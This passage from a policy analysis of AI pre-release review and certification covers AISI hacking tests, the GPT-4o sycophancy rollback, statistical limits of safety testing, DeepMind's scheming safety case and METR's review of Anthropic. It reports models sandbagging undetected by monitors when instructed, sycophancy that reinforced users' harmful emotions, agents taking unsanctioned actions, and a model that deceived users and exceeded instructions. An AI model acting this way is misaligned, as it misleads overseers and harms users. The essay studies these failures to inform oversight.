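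Researchers do not yet seem to have measured whether the Illinois ban reduced the use of AI for therapy or moved people to other chatbots. The ban did lead Slingshot AI, which makes a therapy chatbot called Ash, to stop serving people in Illinois. The company told users in its app that the law had banned products like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in making that argument, and the evidence for its product is limited. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 users of the company's AI without a comparison group. Symptoms fell on average, but 57 percent of users did not respond.

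Some people who lose a specialized AI product would plausibly switch to a general-purpose one, since those are still available. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68 percent of the British adults who had used AI for companionship or emotional support had used general-purpose products. Italians also looked for ways around their country's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, and switching to another chatbot takes less effort than hiding one's location.

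National surveys include too few people from Illinois to answer the question. RAND's sample of 1,009 young people would include only about 40, too few to detect anything but a very large change. A useful study would survey several thousand people in Illinois and neighboring states, and ask former users of therapy apps whether they found a human therapist, switched to ChatGPT, or stopped seeking support.

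## Which harms testing before release finds

A review prevents only the harms that reviewers can detect. Reviewers are good at finding out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, but they find it much harder to establish that a chatbot won't gradually make a depressed person worse.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of simulated computer networks to measure how well AI models can hack. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, the institute reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model never managed it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest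 cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had some advantages that a criminal might not have. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The results therefore show what someone might do after getting around the safeguards, rather than what an ordinary customer could do with the model. Governments need to know about both.

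AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its launch, so such a review can add very little delay once the test exists. But the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to challenge models for much longer, and AISI will now need a harder network to tell the next models apart. Such tests can also do harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a July 2026 test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

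### Flaws that outside testers found

Outside testers can also find weaknesses in safeguards while a developer still has time to fix them. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and other software for its user. Before the launch, AISI found seven ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from using it to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, reports that the company had fixed all seven.

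OpenAI also recruited 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who submitted 179 reports. Sixteen of the reports exceeded the company's threshold for biological risk. For each one, before launch, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on closer inspection that its rules allowed the content.

AISI's success depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and access no attacker would have, including versions of the model without some of its safeguards. A reviewer who could only use the finished product would probably have found fewer flaws.

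The American testing center, CAISI, had early access to the same product but found two serious security flaws only after the release. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Opponents of mandatory review can fairly cite this case as evidence that testing before release can miss serious flaws that a company can fix quickly afterwards. However, the people who found these flaws worked for a government and reported them at once, which criminals would not have done.

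### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

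OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this change and others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the part of the score that had been limiting flattery.

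The company ran four kinds of checks on the update:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
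| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company used outside testers only for frontier models and risky new products, and this update was neither.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable numbers from users and a vague warning from some of its testers. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. The trial was small, but people like being agreed with, so a trial with a million users would probably have given the same misleading result and made OpenAI more confident in it.

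The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Five days is a fast correction, and supporters of releasing first could reasonably count it as a success. But OpenAI was comparing the update with a version that users already knew, and the change was large. If a chatbot became slightly more flattering with each of ten updates, people might never complain.

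### Whether an outside reviewer would have stopped it

An outside reviewer might never have seen the GPT-4o update. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and a law that covered only new models would not have applied to it. GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had needed a separate 30-day review, users would have spent 150 days of that year waiting for finished updates.

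A reviewer using the methods standard at the time would probably have passed the update. Government testers mainly checked whether models would help with weapons and hacking, which had nothing to do with this defect. The reviewer would have seen the same good scores and satisfied users OpenAI saw. A reviewer with no stake in ChatGPT's popularity might have taken the unease of OpenAI's testers more seriously, but would have struggled to justify blocking a popular product because it felt slightly off.

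A reviewer looking for sycophancy could have found it. Researchers had already published simple tests in which the tester asks a model the same question several times, expressing a different opinion each time, and checks whether the answer changes to match. A tester could have run thousands of these questions in a day. Adding one such test could have raised the chance of finding and fixing this defect from close to zero to high without making the review noticeably longer.

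### Harms that build up slowly

A test of single messages won't reveal harm from a series of replies that each seem acceptable but together encourage an unhealthy belief. For example, a user who talks to a chatbot every evening may suspect that a neighbor is spying on them. A sympathetic first reply may be harmless, but by the fiftieth the chatbot may be helping the user plan a confrontation.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots reinforce false beliefs, found that two conversations could contain nearly the same amount of a harmful behavior overall but develop very differently from one message to the next. A tester who looks only at the average could miss a conversation that starts well and ends badly. The study also found large differences between ChatGPT's normal chat interface and the API, which automated tests generally use, so a reviewer who tests only through the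 API may not see how the product behaves.

A product can also fail when each of its parts works as designed. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a hypothetical mental health chatbot that a company provides for its employees. A worker writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One part retrieves the worker's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and the chatbot responds with a crisis plan. The employer then receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Separate tests of the language model and the crisis detector might not reveal the problem.

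Some harms take longer to appear than any review is likely to last. For example, if the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues had lasted only a week, it would have found mostly the early improvement in mood.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer at an unknown rate, p. The chance of seeing no dangerous answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If the trials find none, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that solves

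(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The table applies the rule to a service that answers 10 million health questions a day:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Dangerous answers a day at that rate |
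|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than these limits, or zero, but the test can't establish that. Each user's risk also grows with the number of replies they receive. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who receives 200 replies has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one that is dangerous.

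Some tests are far smaller. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Agent on eight tasks in which it might mistakenly share private data, and it passed every one. The rule of three is only rough for so few trials, but by an exact calculation, the failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 31 percent.

Small tests are much better at proving that a model can do something. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's network in 12 runs out of 12. By the same calculation, its true success rate could be as low as 78 percent, which is almost as worrying as 100 percent. This is one reason government testers have had more success showing that models can hack than anyone has had showing that their medical advice is safe.

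Computers can put 30,000 questions to a chatbot cheaply, but the rule of three works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. The ChatGPT Health triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, collected 960 responses from 60 medical cases. If every response had been right, the highest plausible failure rate for new cases would have been closer to 5 percent (3/60) than to 0.3 percent (3/960). People also can't read so many answers, so they often have another AI model grade them. If that model detects only half of the dangerous answers, 3,000 trials with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 500.

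Testers can find more failures by asking harder questions. On OpenAI's standard test, ChatGPT Agent gave no unsafe answers about self-harm. On a harder set based on real conversations, about 9 percent of its answers to people expressing an intention to harm themselves were unsafe. OpenAI made the second set difficult on purpose, which makes it more useful for finding faults to fix, but neither figure measures how often ordinary users would receive unsafe answers.

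### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models reasoning about how they would be graded or monitored. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that the model does so without instructions, and OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at respecting safety limits. But a few days after the launch, the company added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

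When a model is tested for dangerous abilities, the worry is that it will deliberately underperform. A more ordinary problem in testing health advice is that the questions often don't resemble patients' messages, as in the ChatGPT Health triage study. Reviewers can reduce this problem by using real messages, with permission, and testing the app instead of the model alone.

### Updates after a test

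In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI network in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version, which AISI received later, completed it in six of ten. The newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could easily be chance, but solving the industrial control system is better evidence of a real improvement.

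The published results can also be wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 22, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the original test incorrectly. A reviewer who relied on the company's figures before release would have decided before the correction.

Rerunning the same tests after every update would catch known problems that return, but it would be less likely to catch new ones, as the GPT-4o update showed.

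### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Reviewers can also examine a developer's reasoning without testing the model themselves. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

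1. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting without detection, and would also need to understand its own situation.
2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that safety case by six outsiders, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and did not see any internal risk analysis.

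The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. DeepMind had not specified whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools and memory it might use. It said the argument applied to use within the company, but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The argument was that the model was safe because it lacked certain abilities, but developers work to improve some of those abilities, and DeepMind did not explain when the argument would stop being valid.

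They also challenged the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

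Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks. They judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a decision to release a product, so some of their criticism is harsh. They acknowledge that DeepMind may have meant it only as research. They also praise the company for publishing its reasoning, and few developers explain theirs so clearly.

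Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers define the harm and the system, and state which decision the safety case supports and what would make the case invalid. Developers should share their analysis of how harm could happen, and give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. Reviewers should make their own list of dangers before reading the developer's, so they don't overlook the same things. Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about how the company manages safety, since a model's test results give little information about who would respond if it failed.

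The review took about four months of one person's work. Six people working full-time could in theory do that in about three weeks, so it might fit into a 30-day window. But that covers only one round of comments and leaves the developer no time to reply or fix anything. The same method could work well for an AI therapist, whose maker would have to explain, for example, why a test with healthy volunteers is good evidence about people with severe depression.

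### Better tests for health chatbots

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when users liked the model. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced test sets for mental health conversations and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

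By the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also testing conversations that show a person may be in danger only when read as a whole. Separate tests for teenagers covered subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Other tests checked whether the model refused harmless requests, which matters because a chatbot can pass many safety tests by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these tests.

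These tests cover much more of what could go wrong in a health conversation than the April 2025 tests did. But OpenAI writes most of them, chooses the passing scores and corrects its own mistakes. An independent reviewer could add test conversations that OpenAI has never seen and run them in the finished app, with its memory and safety filters switched on.

Reviewers also need to test products with real people, because simulated users did much better than real ones in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. To test an AI therapist, reviewers could ask several hundred volunteers to use it for a month, with clinicians available, and compare them with a similar group using an ordinary chatbot. That could reveal common problems such as growing dependence. Even if none of 300 volunteers were seriously harmed, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100, so provisional release to a larger group would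 be a sensible next step for a product that might do serious harm.

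## How well reputation and private certification have worked

An auditor without government powers can follow 300 volunteers as they use a therapy chatbot. But somebody has to pay the auditor, and a bad result has to have consequences for the developer. Restaurants, hospitals, factories and banks have relied on public grades or private inspectors for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of these arrangements worked.

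### Restaurant grades and home repairs

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few diners saw the scores. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a 2003 study by the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie, compared restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose. Revenue grew by about 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

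The last result has not held up. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. They found the same fall in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. Diners and restaurants responded to the cards, but it is unclear whether the cards reduced illness.

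In a 2009 paper, Jin and Leslie also studied how reputation worked without the cards. They found that chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones, but that franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's reputation while doing less to maintain it. Independent restaurants were cleaner where they had more repeat customers. Hygiene still improved when the cards were introduced, so reputation alone had not made many kitchens as clean as they could have been.

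Customers on a large American website for home repairs can see both official licenses and other customers' reviews. *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, covers more than a million requests on the site. A plumber's first review noticeably raised their chance of being hired, but confirmation of their license made almost no difference. Stricter licensing laws were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers.

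The study is good evidence that people use reviews, but weaker evidence that reviews keep them safe. A homeowner can see that a tap still leaks but not that the wiring behind a wall is dangerous. Similarly, someone rating a health chatbot usually can't tell whether its advice is dangerous.

### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals that want to treat Medicare patients must pass an inspection, but they may choose a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, instead of a state agency. In a 2018 study in the *BMJ*, Miranda Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. They used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over:

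| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

By the researchers' standard, only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant. The hospitals chose their own inspectors, so even those differences may reflect the kinds of hospital in each group.

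Every hospital in this study had passed some inspection. The study found that private inspection did about as well as government inspection, but it did not test whether either one saves lives. It therefore does not show that accreditation fails, although people often cite it for that claim. Medicare approves the accreditors and can check their work, so the result supports licensed private reviewers more than certificates that nobody oversees.

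### Who pays the inspector

The best experiment on private auditing took place in Gujarat, an Indian state where highly polluting factories must hire an outside auditor. Each factory normally chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues divided 473 factories at random into two groups for a two-year experiment, which they published in 2013. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers changed several rules:

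- Auditors worked at factories chosen for them at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Other engineers measured the pollution again at some factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the second measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory. The factories they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

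Because the rules changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered most. The factories also had reason to care about an honest audit, since Gujarat's environmental regulator could shut them down. An honest report on a chatbot might do less if nobody could shut the chatbot down.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis failed on a much larger scale. The companies selling mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and 83 percent of those securities were later downgraded. The agencies had valuable reputations to protect, but inaccurate ratings took years to discover. Some buyers also cared more about a high rating than an accurate one, because regulations let them hold only highly rated securities.

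Agencies paid by investors might have misjudged house prices too, so an earlier change gives better evidence of how payment affects ratings. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher on average until 1974. Standard & Poor's then raised its own to match.

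A voluntary certificate can attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify what companies told it, and a dubious website had more to gain from a seal than a site that people already trusted.

### Lessons for certifying AI services

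Restaurants responded to the grade cards because customers saw the grades while choosing where to eat. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest once factories no longer chose them and someone else repeated their measurements. Credit ratings had neither safeguard, and investors discovered the errors too late.

A certifier of therapy chatbots could copy the Gujarat rules. Developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the testers, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test is much cheaper for a chatbot than for a smokestack. Deciding what to measure would be harder. Los Angeles graded restaurant kitchens rather than rates of illness, and a certifier that graded only a developer's paperwork might improve the paperwork without helping patients.

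### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangers. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

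The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies scoring zero.

A company may have kept its promises and still scored low because it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses to thieves. Apple had also signed only five months before the cutoff. Some companies that scored zero on protecting weights mostly use other developers' models, so they may have had few weights of their own to protect.

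The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That fits the theory that companies with a reputation to protect behave better, but Apple, which has one of the most valuable brands in the world, was not among them. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Customers had no way to discover broken promises, so they could not punish companies for them. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what any company did.

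### Independent safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades companies on their safety practices. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but outside experts do the grading. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for its plans to keep far more capable AI under human control.

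Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the top four AI companies have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. According to Krishan, Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but its current policy is to consider pausing only if competitors do the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta withdrew their promises.

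The companies changed these promises publicly and still took the top four places, so they could evidently bear the loss of reputation. The new conditions also show that each company was unwilling to stop while its rivals continued, which confirms part of the case for mandatory rules.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but there is no evidence yet on whether a bad grade causes a company to improve or its customers to leave. The index is also of limited use to a hospital choosing a chatbot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform, because they also cover areas such as governance and transparency.

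### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has examined Anthropic in much more depth than any index could. It looked at, among other things, how much AI speeds up the company's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find dangers. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR could read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that exceeding two "seems plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

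METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true but understated the acceleration, and only someone with the private version could have noticed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

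The deeper investigation behind the November review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised them.

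Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company could give the same reason for withholding details that were merely embarrassing, and readers have to take METR's word that these were not. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

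The redactions were at least visible, because METR had the right to disclose them and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier agreement gave Anthropic more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It did neither, but a veto right can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it, because the public may never hear about a review that the company stops.

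The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The company wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes owning no shares in Anthropic. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it uses the company's models for free in its work.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Most importantly, Anthropic can end the arrangement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

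The objection that private evaluators lack power is convincing, since METR could not make Anthropic hand over a document, publish a figure or hold back a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the company, a power no private evaluator has. The suspicion that METR would go easy on Anthropic fits the record less well, since METR published two conclusions that the company presumably did not want.

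The correction was also slow. Anthropic published its report on August 14, and METR's review appeared on November 5, so for 83 days readers had only the company's wording.

Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not cover the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, and the disclosure came about four months after the gap ended. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the company's willingness to reveal problems that it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it is not leaving out the worst.

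### Whether customers punish unsafe products

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a warm and familiar companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and users protested again. By then, families had sued over suicides that followed conversations with the model.

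The people who protested the removal of GPT-4o were a small minority, and some may have been right that it helped them. But their complaints pressured OpenAI to keep a product whose safety was in dispute. Concern for reputation can't be relied on to make a company withdraw a flattering chatbot if its most loyal customers like the flattery.

Safety problems have not obviously slowed ChatGPT's overall growth. It had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April 2025, and about 800 million that October, after the first lawsuit against OpenAI over a user's suicide. It might have grown faster without these events, and researchers do not seem to have isolated their effect on users or revenue.

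Users can leave an AI service quickly over a public dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in one day, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. People needed no expertise to form an opinion on that dispute, but few could notice that a chatbot had become slightly worse at recognizing heart attacks. The one-day jump also doesn't show how many customers stayed away.

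### Business customers and certificates

A large buyer can demand evidence that an individual buyer can't. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* reports that Amazon now requires approval before sellers can offer AI toys and has removed most unapproved chatbot toys for children. Losing access to Amazon may hurt a toy maker almost as much as a legal ban. Amazon can impose such a rule without a new law, but it also decides what counts as safe.

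Many corporate customers ask software suppliers for security audits, and some AI companies have obtained certificates under the international standard for managing AI. These audits and certificates mostly show that a company has procedures and follows them. A clinic could not use them to judge whether a chatbot gives good advice about medication.

The US government may have more influence than any private customer. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) explains how a voluntary safety check can turn into a requirement for suppliers. FedRAMP, a security program for cloud services, began as guidance to federal agencies. Companies soon needed it in practice to sell to those agencies, and it later became law. An agency buying AI could similarly start by giving bidders credit for taking part in government testing, and later reject those that had not taken part.

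These demands can spread beyond the government. Federal contractors may pass them on to their own suppliers, so an AI developer with no federal contract could still have to comply. Tillipman also cites a rule requiring federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than to maintain two versions, and other buyers began to ask for the same evidence.

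Customers create demand for certificates, but some of the strongest demand comes from the federal government, which also writes the law. That demand will do little to get health chatbots certified while federal testing leaves out medical advice.

### Why companies held models back in 2026

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay are good evidence that companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety without being ordered to. Anthropic did so even after weakening its promise to pause development unilaterally, although delaying a release is a smaller step. The delay of GPT-5.6 is not evidence of this, because the government had asked for it.

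Both companies also had reason to fear the government. It had forced Anthropic's models off the market in June. Earlier in the year, according to Tillipman, it had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its technology, but a court temporarily blocked both measures. Tillipman thinks companies accept voluntary testing partly to protect their federal business and partly because cooperation is the best argument against a mandatory system.

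Lawsuits were a growing threat too. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that support was growing for making AI companies pay for harm even when they were not careless. The state frontier laws probably mattered less, because California's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with six weeks of revenue from a leading model.

A company that cared only about profit might therefore have made the same decision. Suppose a six-week delay costs $300 million, and releasing the model immediately carries a 5 percent chance of a ban or court judgment that costs $10 billion. The expected loss from an immediate release is $500 million, so the company waits. At a 2 percent chance, the expected loss would be $200 million, and the company would release the model immediately.

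Fear of the law can't fully explain why AI companies take safety precautions. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because of concerns about misuse, although no government was threatening to regulate such models. But OpenAI had no commercial product to delay, so it lost much less by waiting than a company with one would. xAI answers to the same courts and federal government as Anthropic but received an F in the safety index, so companies under similar legal pressure can behave very differently.

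Commercial judgment alone may explain OpenAI's decision. GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded their instructions, and businesses that gave it access to their files would soon have noticed. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence of restraint, because criminals who misuse a model mostly harm people who are not the company's customers. Neither company was responding to bad health advice, which is less likely than either of these problems to alarm a government or drive customers away.
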